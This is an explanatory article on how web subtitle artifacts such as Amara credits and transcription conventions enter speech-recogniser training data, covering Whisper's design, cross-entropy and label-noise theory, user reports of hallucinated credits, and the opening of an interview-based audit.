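# The gap between training data and the process being modelled in speech transcription

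## How speech recognisers are trained on subtitles and transcripts

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, voice assistants and automatic captions all depend on it. A modern recogniser is a neural network that developers train on stretches of audio, each paired with the text the network should produce. A person or a program has to supply that text first, and it is not always a record of what somebody said.

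The last 30 seconds of a web video might contain music but no speech, while the subtitle file has the line "Subtitles by the Amara.org community". Amara is a website where volunteers write subtitles for other people's videos. A developer who collects the video for training gets the music paired with that line, although the correct transcript is empty.

Software added many of these closing credits. In *Where do I see if another's youtube channel is linked to Amara?*, Fredze asked Amara's support forum how to recognise a linked channel. Another user quoted Amara's own tutorial, which said the link worked partly by "appending a final subtitle (if space allows)", and added that many channel owners had switched the link on without realising this. A volunteer subtitler had already tested it around the start of 2013, in the thread *Misgivings about the "Sync subtitles" feature (Account page)*. After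 the volunteer added Italian subtitles on Amara, the YouTube version had an extra last line, "Subtitles by the community". The wording has varied, and Amara later dropped the line for videos that belonged to teams. Because the credit fits only where no other subtitle is on screen, it will tend to sit over music or silence. Amara now tells visitors to its support site that AI developers may be training on public videos with its subtitles, and that their systems may be picking up the credit from there. Amara can't see anybody's training data, so this is a suspicion, but a reasonable one.

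The target process is what the developer wants the model to capture, which in this example is the step from speech to a record of the words spoken. The labelling process is what produced the training text, including the volunteers and captioning firms, their habits, and the software that appends credits. The two processes give the same result for most of the video, but in the last 30 seconds the labelling process produces five words where the target process would produce none. Those words are an artifact, meaning text that comes from the labelling process and not from the speech.

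Suppose a speaker says "I, uh, I want it" and a captioner types "I want it". Few viewers would call the caption wrong, even though it leaves words out. The captioner has followed a transcription convention, a rule (often tacit) about what to write down and how. A verbatim transcript keeps the "uh" and the repeated "I", while an intended transcript keeps only the fluent content the speaker meant to convey. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) deals with recognisers that can produce either. To get both versions of the same recordings, it uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite verbatim transcripts by fixed rules, which strip fillers, collapse repetitions and false starts into the corrected wording, drop broken-off words, and tidy numbers and dates. Stripping the filler from the example leaves "I, I want it", and collapsing the repetition leaves "I want it".

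A fairly practical way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether a program could derive the text from the spoken words alone. It could derive the captioner's version, but not the Amara credit, which corresponds to no speech. People disagree about whether a recogniser should follow the captioner's convention, but nobody wants it to output the credit.

### Ready-made labels in bulk

Developers accept such text because they want a lot of it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the recogniser Whisper, puts a typical academic dataset of transcribed speech at about 1,000 hours. One earlier project pooled seven existing datasets to reach 5,140 hours. Other groups reached 10,000 and 30,000 hours by no longer requiring a human to check every transcript. OpenAI used 680,000 hours of audio that already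 had transcripts on the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English and another 125,000 paired speech in other languages with English text, which leaves roughly 438,000 hours of English.

Training on ready-made labels without checking each one by hand is called weak supervision. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a survey by Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), describes it as a bet that scale and variety can stand in for careful curation. The approach did improve robustness. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a model trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The two models did equally well on LibriSpeech, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on the other datasets in the comparison, none of which it had been trained on.

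OpenAI filtered the collection, chiefly to remove the output of other recognisers, but left the wording of the remaining transcripts nearly unchanged. Whisper was trained to predict this raw text, including its punctuation, capitals and number formats, so that it wouldn't need the extra component older systems used to turn bare lower-case words into readable prose. But the raw text also contains whatever else the labelling process introduced.

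Radford and colleagues found that early Whisper models tended to add plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many web transcripts include the speaker's name, which the transcriber knew, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal it. The researchers fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

Later versions of Whisper use a different mixture of training data. According to the large-v3 model card (the description a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that the previous version, large-v2, had transcribed. A transcript that one model writes and another trains on is called a pseudo-label. So large-v2 labelled four fifths of large-v3's training audio, and those labels reflect whatever large-v2 had picked up from the web. OpenAI reports that large-v3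 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages.

### From sound to text in Whisper

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. For training, OpenAI cut each recording into windows of this length and paired each window with the part of the transcript that fell within it. A preliminary step turns the sound into a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 columns per window. A neural network called the encoder halves the number of columns and converts the result into a sequence of internal representations, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound.

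A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a special marker. For audio $x$ and a transcript made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the model computes

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x).$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the audio $x$ and the text so far. Without $x$, the formula would describe an ordinary language model, which continues a piece of text. Radford and colleagues therefore call the decoder an audio-conditional language model. Tabrej and colleagues contrast it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the prediction at each moment depends on the audio but not on the symbols already written. A CTC model therefore learns no language model of its own, and developers often attach a separate one.

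The decoder's knowledge of text helps when the audio is ambiguous, since "I want it" is a more likely sentence than "I wand it". But it also lets the decoder produce fluent text with very little help from the audio. OpenAI's model card warns of hallucination, which is output text with no basis in the audio, as distinct from a misheard word. OpenAI hypothesises that this happens because the models mix predicting the next word with transcribing the sound. The hallucinated text is often a subtitle credit, and the reason depends on what a model learns from mislabelled windows.

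Before any words, the decoder produces a few tokens that specify the task. One identifies the language, out of 99. Another selects transcription or translation into English, and a third turns time stamps off if the user doesn't want them. If nobody speaks in a window, the model should predict a no-speech token instead of the language token. Radford and colleagues therefore also trained it on windows without speech, sampled at a reduced rate. They hoped the same model could then handle voice activity detection, the task of deciding which stretches of audio contain speech. Many other systems use a separate program for this.

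This can go wrong at the end of the Amara video, where the window contains music and the correct target is the no-speech token. A blank subtitle file would produce that target, but if the file contains the credit, the pairing rule makes the credit the text for the decoder to predict, and nothing in the pair marks it as a mistake.

Radford and colleagues found that the probability of the no-speech token was not enough on its own to identify silent windows. Detection improved when they added a second test, so that a window counts as silent only if the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the decoded text is below −1, which means that the decoder was unsure of its words. If the decoder confidently writes a stock phrase over silence, the window fails the second test and the phrase stays in the transcript. OpenAI trained Whisper to predict the no-speech token, so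 Zolkepli (2026) is literally wrong to write, in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, that silence is not a token Whisper can emit, but the claim is closer to how Whisper behaves on silent audio than the design would suggest.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings to that length. For longer recordings, it uses its predicted time stamps to set where the next window starts, and it can pass the text of one window to the decoder as context for the next. A mistake in one window can therefore affect the next.

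### Counting errors

The usual measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). It needs a reference transcript, the text against which an evaluator scores the output. With $S$ words substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted, and $N$ words in the reference,

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

| Reference | Output | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want it | I went it | 1 substitution | 1/3 = 33% |
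| I uh I want it | I want it | 2 deletions | 2/5 = 40% |
| I want it | I want it subtitles by the Amara.org community | 5 insertions | 5/3 = 167% |
| (empty) | subtitles by the Amara.org community | 5 insertions | undefined |

Each substitution or deletion uses up a word of the reference, so together they cannot exceed $N$. Insertions have no limit, so a rate above 100% is a sign of inserted text. Zolkepli took a version of Whisper that another group had adapted to Malay and tested it on recordings in 58 languages. Its character error rate (the same calculation with characters in place of words) was 1.26, or 126%, for the typical language, compared with 0.075 for the unadapted large-v3.

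WER can't be calculated for the last row of the table because the reference has no words to divide by. Researchers who test recognisers on silence, music or noise therefore have to count how often any text appears. In long recordings, WER can be calculated, but invented text is hard to notice in the score. Five invented words at the end of a 5,000-word interview add only a tenth of a percentage point.

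The output in the second row is the captioner's sensible version, yet it scores worse than the misheard "went" above it, because WER measures agreement with a reference that has a labelling process of its own. Radford and colleagues point out that WER penalises harmless differences of style, so they wrote a text normaliser, a program that evens out spelling, contractions and number formats before the comparison. On several datasets this cut the measured WER by up to half. They were also concerned that a normaliser developed alongside Whisper would favour Whisper, and when they compared theirs with an independent one, it did lower Whisper's error rates noticeably more on three of the datasets. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public ranking of recognisers, uses a procedure closely modelled on OpenAI's, which also deletes fillers such as "uh".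 In the example, this leaves "I I want it" as the reference and lowers the WER from 40% to 25%, with the missing repetition still counted as an error.

### Whisper's place in 2026

Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, at least for English. As of 8 October 2025, Srivastav and colleagues ranked large-v3 25th of 64 models, with an average WER of 7.44% against 5.63% for the leader, NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B, a difference of about one more error per 55 words. A later third-party copy of the ranking, Codesota's *Open ASR Leaderboard*, lists IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B first at 5.33%. Whisper does better in some other languages and on long recordings. When Srivastav and colleagues compared six models on five other European languages, large-v3 had the lowest error rate for Portuguese and came close to the best for Spanish. On long recordings such as podcasts and lectures, Hugging Face's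 *Open ASR Leaderboard* article ranks it first among open models, behind some closed commercial ones.

Whisper large-v3 is still widely used. Zolkepli gives about 4.6 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, against 568,000 for the nearest open rival, NVIDIA's Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. Download counts are a crude measure, since one server can fetch the same file many times, but the gap is eightfold. Zolkepli attributes it to Whisper's coverage of 99 languages to Parakeet's 25, a licence that permits commercial use, and Whisper's ability to handle speakers who change language mid-sentence. He also cites adoption, but that seems to be the thing that needs explaining. OpenAI has also released a faster variant, *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, which is large-v3 with 28 of its 32 decoder layers removed and some further training. Its quality is slightly lower.

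Other speech recognisers are also trained on Whisper's transcripts. Distil-Whisper, a smaller English model, and Kotoba-Whisper, a Japanese one, both learned from Whisper's pseudo-labels. According to Zolkepli, the models trained on Granary, NVIDIA's speech corpus in 25 languages, also learned from them. These models include Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. A company that switches from Whisper to Parakeet, its nearest rival, therefore still depends partly on Whisper's transcripts, although NVIDIA's pipeline has a stage for filtering out hallucinations first. Whisper can also shape a training set without producing any of its labels. For its clean recordings, *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* used Whisper-medium to transcribe every sample and kept only those whose existing label was within 3% WER of Whisper's version. This was meant to remove bad labels and presumably does, but it also removes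 correct labels that differ too much from Whisper's output.

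## What theory says a model learns from such transcripts

To train a recogniser, developers adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to the text that came with each recording. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, measures how far the network falls short. For audio $x$ and a text $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss is

$$-\log q(y\mid x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x),$$

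where $q$ is the probability that the network computes. The loss is zero when the network gives the text a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. When OpenAI trained Whisper, according to Radford and colleagues, the loss left out only the earlier text that the decoder received as context. A token in a subtitle credit therefore counts as much as a token of speech.

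### Why the loss favours the labels over the words

Suppose the training set contains many copies of the same audio $x$, with various texts attached. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the share of copies that have the text $y$. The average loss over these copies is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)+\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum on the right doesn't contain $q$, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative. Since $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$,

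$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\le\sum_y p(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right)\le 1-1=0,$$

and the divergence is minus the left-hand side. It reaches zero only when $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ for every text. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a network that reproduces the frequencies of the training data. The same argument applies to each next token, given the audio and the text so far. Real recordings never repeat exactly, but a network gives similar outputs for similar audio, so the result carries over approximately.

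The words spoken don't appear anywhere in this derivation. To bring them in, call them $w$ and split the frequencies into two factors:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_w p(w\mid x)\,p(y\mid w,x).$$

The factor $p(w\mid x)$ belongs to the target process and $p(y\mid w,x)$ to the labelling process. If captioners always typed exactly what the speaker said, the second factor would be 1 for $y=w$ and 0 otherwise, and the network would learn the target process. In practice it learns the combination, and nothing in the loss separates the two. When the speech is perfectly clear, only one $w$ is possible, and the sum reduces to $p(y\mid w,x)$, which describes only the captioners' habits.

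The same argument explains why early Whisper models added wrong speaker names. When the voice alone doesn't identify the speaker, the network minimises its loss by spreading probability over names that are common in such recordings.

### A worked example with silence

Suppose a developer has 1,000 segments of silence, of which 950 have no text, 30 have the text "Thanks for watching" and 20 have a subtitle credit. A recogniser learns little from long stretches of silence, so the developer keeps only 19 of the 950 segments without text, but all 50 with text.

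| Text attached to the silence | Before | Share | After | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 95.0% | 19 | 27.5% |
| Thanks for watching | 30 | 3.0% | 30 | 43.5% |
| A subtitle credit | 20 | 2.0% | 20 | 29.0% |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so a network that has learned the original shares outputs nothing for silent segments. After the developer's cut, it outputs "Thanks for watching" for every silent segment. The curation step caused this fault, since nobody added any bad labels.

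The problem is how the developer chose which segments to drop. If they had used a speech detector and thinned all 1,000 segments at the same rate, the shares would have stayed at about 95%, 3% and 2%. But a developer who treats an empty transcript as the sign of silence removes only correct examples. OpenAI did reduce the number of speechless segments in Whisper's training data. If it identified them by their empty transcripts, the easy way to do it, the credits over music and silence would have stayed in the data.

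A milder cut can also do harm. If the developer keeps 60 empty segments, "no text" is still the most likely answer, but its share is 60 out of 110, or 54.5%. Whisper's silence test requires a no-speech probability above 0.6, so a network that gives "no text" a probability of 54.5% would fail the test on every silent segment.

The fault can also arise without a cut, because silent segments differ from one another. Suppose 60 of the original 1,000 segments have the kind of music that closes a web video, and all 50 texts are attached to those. Only 10 of the 60 are then empty, and "Thanks for watching" has a share of 50% among them, against 3% for silence as a whole. Healy's *The Sound of Silence*, a short post on Whisper's credits, gives a similar explanation, that the model has learned to treat silence as the end of the recording. The language token narrows the comparison further. Once the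 decoder has chosen Arabic, only the shares among silent segments with Arabic labels matter, so one prolific Arabic subtitler could dominate them while contributing a negligible part of the whole collection.

### Several conventions in one training set

The same reasoning applies to transcription conventions, except that here each of the competing texts may be acceptable. If $s$ stands for the convention that a captioner followed, then

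$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s).$$

The training data doesn't record $s$, so the network has to infer it from the audio and the text so far. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* limits $s$ to two values, verbatim and intended.

Captioners' mistakes can make the decoder mix conventions within a transcript. If captioners made no mistakes and the network had learned the frequencies exactly, the first word on which the conventions differ would reveal which one is in force, and every later word would follow it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a speaker says "Uh, I want it, uh, now", and the first "uh" is faint. Of the captioners, 70% mean to write a verbatim transcript and 30% an intended one. The verbatim captioners always catch the second "uh" but miss the first 45% of the time.

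| Transcript | Share of captioners |
|---|---|
| Uh I want it uh now | 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% |
| I want it uh now | 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5% |
| I want it now | 30.0% |

A greedy decoder starts with "I", which has a probability of 61.5%. After "I want it", the next word is "uh" with probability 31.5/61.5, or 51.2%, and "now" with 48.8%, so the decoder writes "I want it uh now". This keeps one filler and drops the other, which neither convention allows, and it isn't the most common transcript in the data. Beam search, which keeps several candidates open, would have found the full verbatim version. The candidates can differ widely, though, and for recordings with hesitations, *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* puts the typical gap between Whisper's two most different candidates at about 15% of characters.

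Transcripts of long recordings can also mix conventions, because $p(s\mid x)$ depends on the audio in each 30-second window. If one window sounds a little more like a court hearing and the next more like a lecture, the verbatim convention might have a probability of 55% in the first and 45% in the second. Unless the decoder is also given the earlier text, the transcript then changes convention at the boundary, which a human captioner would be unlikely to do. A mode tag, a token that specifies the convention, avoids this problem by supplying $s$, so the network only has to learn $p(y\mid x,s)$.

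### Which errors average out

Only some of the captioners' mistakes average out over 680,000 hours. Research on label noise mostly concerns classification, in which each input has one correct label from a fixed list of $c$ classes. Predicting the next token is classification with the vocabulary as the list of classes.

The most benign case is uniform noise, in which each label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong and all wrong labels are equally likely. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, work out the effect. If $m^*_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $m_k(x)$ its probability under the noisy labels,

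$$m_k(x)=\left(1-\frac{c\,\epsilon}{c-1}\right)m^*_k(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{c-1}.$$

Symmetric label noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same amount, so the most probable class stays the most probable as long as the factor is positive, which requires $\epsilon<(c-1)/c$. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. At 50% noise, a label that was certain keeps half the probability, and each of the nine wrong ones gets about 5.6%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) concludes that a neural network classifier whose estimates converge on the noisy probabilities still reaches the best possible accuracy on clean labels. Its probabilities still reflect the noise, however, which matters for a system like Whisper that compares probabilities with fixed thresholds.

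This result assumes a network flexible enough to match the noisy probabilities. For more limited networks, *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a guarantee that depends on the loss. It requires a symmetric loss, one that adds up to the same constant $C$ over all possible labels, whatever the network predicts. If $R$ is the expected loss on correct labels, the expected loss under uniform noise is

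$$(1-\epsilon)R+\frac{\epsilon}{c-1}(C-R)=\left(1-\frac{c\,\epsilon}{c-1}\right)R+\frac{\epsilon\,C}{c-1}.$$

Any network that minimises $R$ also minimises this, under the same condition on $\epsilon$ as before. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates the guarantee for the limit of infinite data. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. With two classes, the losses for the two labels add up to 1.39 when the network predicts 50% for each, and to 4.62 when it predicts 99% and 1%. So only the argument from a flexible network applies to a recogniser that minimises cross-entropy.

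The 2017 paper also covers noise whose rate varies from input to input. If some classifier has zero loss on the correct labels, minimizing a symmetric loss still finds it, provided that the wrong labels remain equally likely and the noise rate stays below $(c-1)/c$ for every input. So the fact that captioners make more mistakes in noisy recordings than in clear ones does not by itself prevent a model from learning the correct transcripts. There are many ways to mistype a sentence, and each particular typo is rare compared with the correct version.

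An artifact is different because the same wrong text recurs. Oyen and colleagues calculate that if errors in a class spread evenly over $s$ wrong labels, the correct label loses its lead at a noise rate of $s/(s+1)$ (their $s$ is a number of labels, not a convention). With five wrong labels that is 83%, but with only one it is 50%, however many classes there are. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives a formula for two classes with unequal error rates, which fits the silence example if the classes are "text" and "no text":

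$$\tilde p(\text{text}\mid x)=(1-e_{\text{text}}-e_{\text{none}})\,p(\text{text}\mid x)+e_{\text{text}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{text}}$ is the rate at which segments that should be empty contain text, and $e_{\text{none}}$ is the rate at which segments that should contain text are empty. For a silent segment, the true probability of text is zero, so the learned probability is $e_{\text{text}}$, which is 5% before the developer's cut and 72.5% after it. Collecting more data in the same way would not change either figure.

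The harm also depends on where the errors fall. Oyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data, points in a plane from up to ten classes, and placed the wrong labels in different regions. The most damaging errors fell on points far from any class boundary, where the correct answer was clearest, and always switched the label to the likeliest wrong class. Accuracy then dropped noticeably with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. The data were simple, and the researchers designed the noise to be as harmful as possible. But a credit transcribed over silence is similar in that the correct answer is obvious and the wrong one hardly varies. Such credits can do harm even if they are a tiny share of the training set, as long as they appear in a large share of the transcripts of closing music.

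Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, treat the clean and noisy data as two domains with the same inputs and different label probabilities, an arrangement known as posterior drift. They measure how much the noisy probabilities $\tilde\eta$ reveal about the clean ones $\eta$ at an input $x$ by the relative signal strength,

$$\mathcal M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde\eta_i(x)-\tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i\eta_i(x)-\eta_j(x)},$$

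with $0/0$ counted as infinite. In the silence example the clean probabilities are 1 for no text and 0 for the other two. Before the cut, the smallest ratio is $(0.95-0.03)/(1-0)=0.92$, so the noisy labels are nearly as informative as clean ones. After the cut, "Thanks for watching" is itself the noisy maximum, the numerator for it is zero, and the signal strength is zero.

Zhu and colleagues prove that weak signal limits what any training method can guarantee. If a fraction $\delta$ of inputs may lie where the signal is weak or absent, then in the worst case the extra error is at least $(1-1/K)\,\delta$ for $K$ classes, regardless of the amount of data. They also show that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, comes close to this limit, so a cleverer algorithm can't do much better in the worst case without outside information. For a speech recogniser, that information might be a list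 of known credits or a program that detects speech.

### Overfitting, input shift and shortcut learning

In July 2025, users of the discussion site Hacker News argued about a report that Whisper transcribes complete silence in Arabic as a translator's credit. In the copy of the thread on frontpage, dlcarrier calls this "Classic overfitting". wongarsu disagrees because "the network does exactly what the training data demands". For wongarsu, overfitting would mean learning details that are too specific, such as a link between one pattern of faint noise and one copyright notice. Whisper instead produces a suitable credit in several languages, which looks like successful generalisation from bad labels.

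The user maxbond accepts this account of the mechanism but still calls the result overfitting, because the credits make the model worse on new audio and reflect the training data rather than the spoken language it is meant to model. For maxbond, overfitting is the symptom and dirty data is the cause. A fourth user, stingraycharles, objects that any wrong answer would then count as overfitting. This objection goes too far because, as maxbond replies, a model can also err by learning too little from its data.

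The two sides disagree about what counts as new audio. The usual check for overfitting, described in the lecture slides *Overfitting Neural Networks* (Guerzhoy, 2016), is to split one dataset into parts, train on the first and compare performance on all of them. If the held-out part consists of web videos with their subtitles as found, it also contains credits, and a model that predicts them scores better there. Predicting credits lowers the score only on carefully transcribed audio. Under the usual definition, then, wongarsu is right. Overfitting comes from having a limited sample and fades as the sample grows, whereas the derivation above shows that the best possible model for unlimited data still predicts the credits. Radford and colleagues considered overfitting a small concern for the original Whisper because training made only two to three passes over the data. They later trained large-v2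 for 2.5 times as many passes, with extra safeguards against overfitting. There is no particular reason to expect such safeguards to remove a pattern that recurs in thousands of separate videos.

Some overfitting may also occur. The user xg15 points out that silence has many inconsistent labels in the training data, and suggests that the model might use tiny variations between silent segments to predict the next label. That would be real overfitting, but it would have more effect on which credit appears than on whether one appears.

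Input shift means that the audio changes between training and use while the correct transcript for any given audio stays the same. Radford and colleagues report that models trained on LibriSpeech's audiobook readings match or beat a human on LibriSpeech but make about twice as many errors as a human on other datasets. Accurate labels can't prevent this, because the training set lacks the right kinds of audio. With subtitle credits it is the other way round: the training set has plenty of closing music, and the labels are wrong. (The LibriSpeech comparison isn't perfectly clean, as the other datasets also have their own transcription conventions.)

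In shortcut learning, the labels are correct, but the model predicts them from a cue that happens to accompany them in one dataset. Radford and colleagues mention a computer vision model that gained 9.2% in accuracy on the image collection ImageNet after further training on it, but showed no average gain on seven other collections of the same kinds of object. They suspect that such models rely on quirks of a dataset that people don't notice. Whisper may similarly use closing music as a cue for credits, but this cue does harm only because the label is wrong. Replacing every credit with an empty transcript would make the same cue lead to the correct output. Correcting labels would not help the ImageNet model, because its labels were presumably already correct.

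### What the theory leaves open

The derivation determines the best output only for audio that occurs in training. The average loss weights each kind of audio by how often it occurs, so a network can output anything for audio that never occurs without raising its loss. Perfect digital silence may be such a case, since most recordings contain some hiss. A finite network's output for such audio depends on its architecture, the course of its training and what it learned from other audio.

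The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reports that Whisper consistently added phrases typical of YouTube when transcribing a 2011 Ethiopian television broadcast in Amharic, although the programme contains nothing of the kind. Amharic news is presumably rare in Whisper's training data, so the decoder plausibly fell back on common endings from other videos. The derivation doesn't predict this, however, because it is equally compatible with an empty output or gibberish.

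The source of a particular output also can't be determined from the theory. A network that writes "Thanks for watching" over silence may have learned it from captions that someone added to silent endings. It may also have learned it from accurate captions of presenters saying the phrase, if the subtitles ran a few seconds late and fell over the silence that followed. Or the phrase may have come from pseudo-labels in which another recogniser had invented it. All three produce the same $p(y\mid x)$, which is all the network learns. Zhu and colleagues note that researchers can estimate how correct labels turn into noisy ones only under further assumptions. Identifying the responsible artifact requires looking at the training data, or changing it and training again.

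## User reports and audits of real recordings

The Arabic credit that Hacker News users argued about in July 2025 reads "Translation by Nancy Qanqar", the kind of line translators often put at the end of a film's subtitles. The original report that Whisper transcribed silence as this credit appeared on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Whisper's code. Other users replied with equivalents from other languages, several of which Healy quotes. One user gets the German "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", a notice that the public broadcaster ZDF made the subtitles for funk, a publicly funded online network. Another gets "Vielen Dank" ("many thanks"), which could come from almost anywhere. Romanian transcripts have ended with a request to like and subscribe.

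The Hacker News thread *Complete silence is always hallucinated as "ترجمة نانسي قنقر" in Arabic* has more examples. One user reports that Whisper usually turns music into "subtitles made by JohnyX" in Czech, and another that Russian transcripts often end with a credit to DimaTorzok. A third user most often got "Subtitles by the community". Amara's software used to add this line to YouTube videos, which is independent evidence of how this particular phrase got into real subtitles.

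Users in the thread dispute one Chinese example. One reported a notice that the text is for study or research only and that viewers should delete it after 48 hours. Volunteers add this notice when they subtitle pirated films. Another user had never seen it with large-v3 and suggested that such subtitles are part of the video image, so a developer can't easily extract them. A third replied that fan subtitles usually come as a separate text stream, at least in English. In *the chinese training data of the model is contaminated*, bookwoods123 reported two other lines in transcripts of recordings longer than half an hour. One asks viewers to like, subscribe, share and donate in support of a named programme. The other credits a subtitle volunteer, followed immediately by what looks like the name of a drama channel. Both large-v3 and its cut-down variant, large-v3-turbo, produced these lines.

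The most extreme case is an Italian file described in *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A user reports 288 consecutive subtitles with the text "Sottotitoli e revisione a cura di QTSS" ("subtitles and revision by QTSS"). The three that the user copied start exactly 30 seconds apart, the length of a Whisper window. If the rest are spaced the same way, Whisper produced the credit once per window for about 2 hours and 24 minutes of audio. The mistakes may not be independent, since a credit passed on as context for the next window makes another one more likely. The same user also got the Amara credit in Italian and French, and a line that credits a British website and thanks viewers in Welsh. In *Subtítulos creados por Amara.org*, another user reports the French Amara credit at the end of transcripts, along with the word "soustitreur" ("subtitler").

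English sign-offs also appear in transcripts of speech in other languages. In the GDELT Project's published transcript of the Amharic news broadcast, large-v1 produced "I hope you enjoyed this video" about 40 times in 20 minutes, mostly at 30-second intervals. The large-v3 excerpt has different lines, including a promise to answer questions in the comments.

A transcription credit can also replace speech in a transcript. In *'Transcription Outsourcing, LLC' repeated throughout whisper transcript*, a user submitted a clip from a podcast about willpower several times, and each time Whisper returned "Transcripts provided by Transcription Outsourcing, LLC" over and over. The company is real and, according to Ditto Transcripts' *Denver transcription services*, is now called Ditto. The user's software passed the transcript to ChatGPT, which summarised the podcast as a video highlighting the company's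 services.

Other reports concern the way subtitles describe sound. One Hacker News user used Whisper to transcribe a Mandarin video in which somebody had a cold. Whisper transcribed the sniffling as "\* crying \*" and a cough as "\* door closing \*", then made the next line of dialogue unfriendly. It also put invented names in front of speakers' lines. Subtitles for deaf viewers contain sound descriptions and speaker names, so Whisper's output followed their format even though the content was wrong.

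Users also notice transcription conventions, and they don't always mind them. In the forum thread *How to avoid Hallucinations in Whisper transcriptions?*, somebody who transcribes performed narration complains that "Well, maybe… maybe we don't need to do that" lost its second "maybe". Another participant tested this on their own recording. Whisper kept the repetition when the prompt (text that the decoder treats as the preceding transcript) contained hesitations, and dropped it when there was no prompt. A third user had a client who finished dictating a letter, then said "oh sorry" and gave an instruction to add a sentence. The user was delighted that Whisper left out the "oh sorry".

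### What a matching phrase can prove

These reports come from many people with different recordings, languages and versions of Whisper. Together they leave little doubt that Whisper writes subtitle text that nobody spoke. A model might produce "Thanks for watching" from a general knowledge of English, but it could not get the name QTSS from a general knowledge of Italian, so that name was almost certainly in the training data.

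It is harder to say where in the data the DimaTorzok credit came from. The Hacker News user who reported it searched YouTube for the name and found no video with it in the subtitles. The credit may have come from subtitle files that circulate separately from YouTube, or the search may have missed it. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has not released the data. In *Source of audio used to train Whisper*, mahelona asked where OpenAI had found 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian, and another user replied that only OpenAI knows.

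Individual reports are also poor evidence of what triggers a credit. A commenter in the Transcription Outsourcing thread blames the user's prompt, which gave instructions instead of the preceding transcript, and argues that a formal ending was a natural continuation of such an odd beginning. This could explain why the credit appeared in that file, although Whisper must have learned the company's name somewhere. In *Hallucinated text output when speaking in mixed languages*, a user of the dictation app Monologue set the output to Vietnamese and then spoke French. The app returned a Vietnamese request to subscribe to a channel called Lalaschool. The report doesn't name the model behind the app, so it is weak evidence about Whisper.

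The reports also don't show how often transcription fails, because people rarely post about good transcripts. Results change over time, too. The user in the hallucinations thread who had sometimes seen "Thanks for watching!" at the end of Japanese transcripts had kept other recordings whose transcripts were always cut off or full of repeated characters. Later, the same recordings were transcribed correctly with the same settings.

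### An audit of 13,140 interview segments

Estimating a failure rate requires choosing a set of recordings in advance and counting the failures. Laboratory tests such as *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations* (2025) use audio without speech. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used real interviews.

The researchers took the recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive. It contains interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group who don't. Participants talked about their lives, described pictures and retold stories such as Cinderella. The licence permits only research use, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained on the archive. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control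 group. They sent every segment to OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. They set the language to English and changed no other settings.

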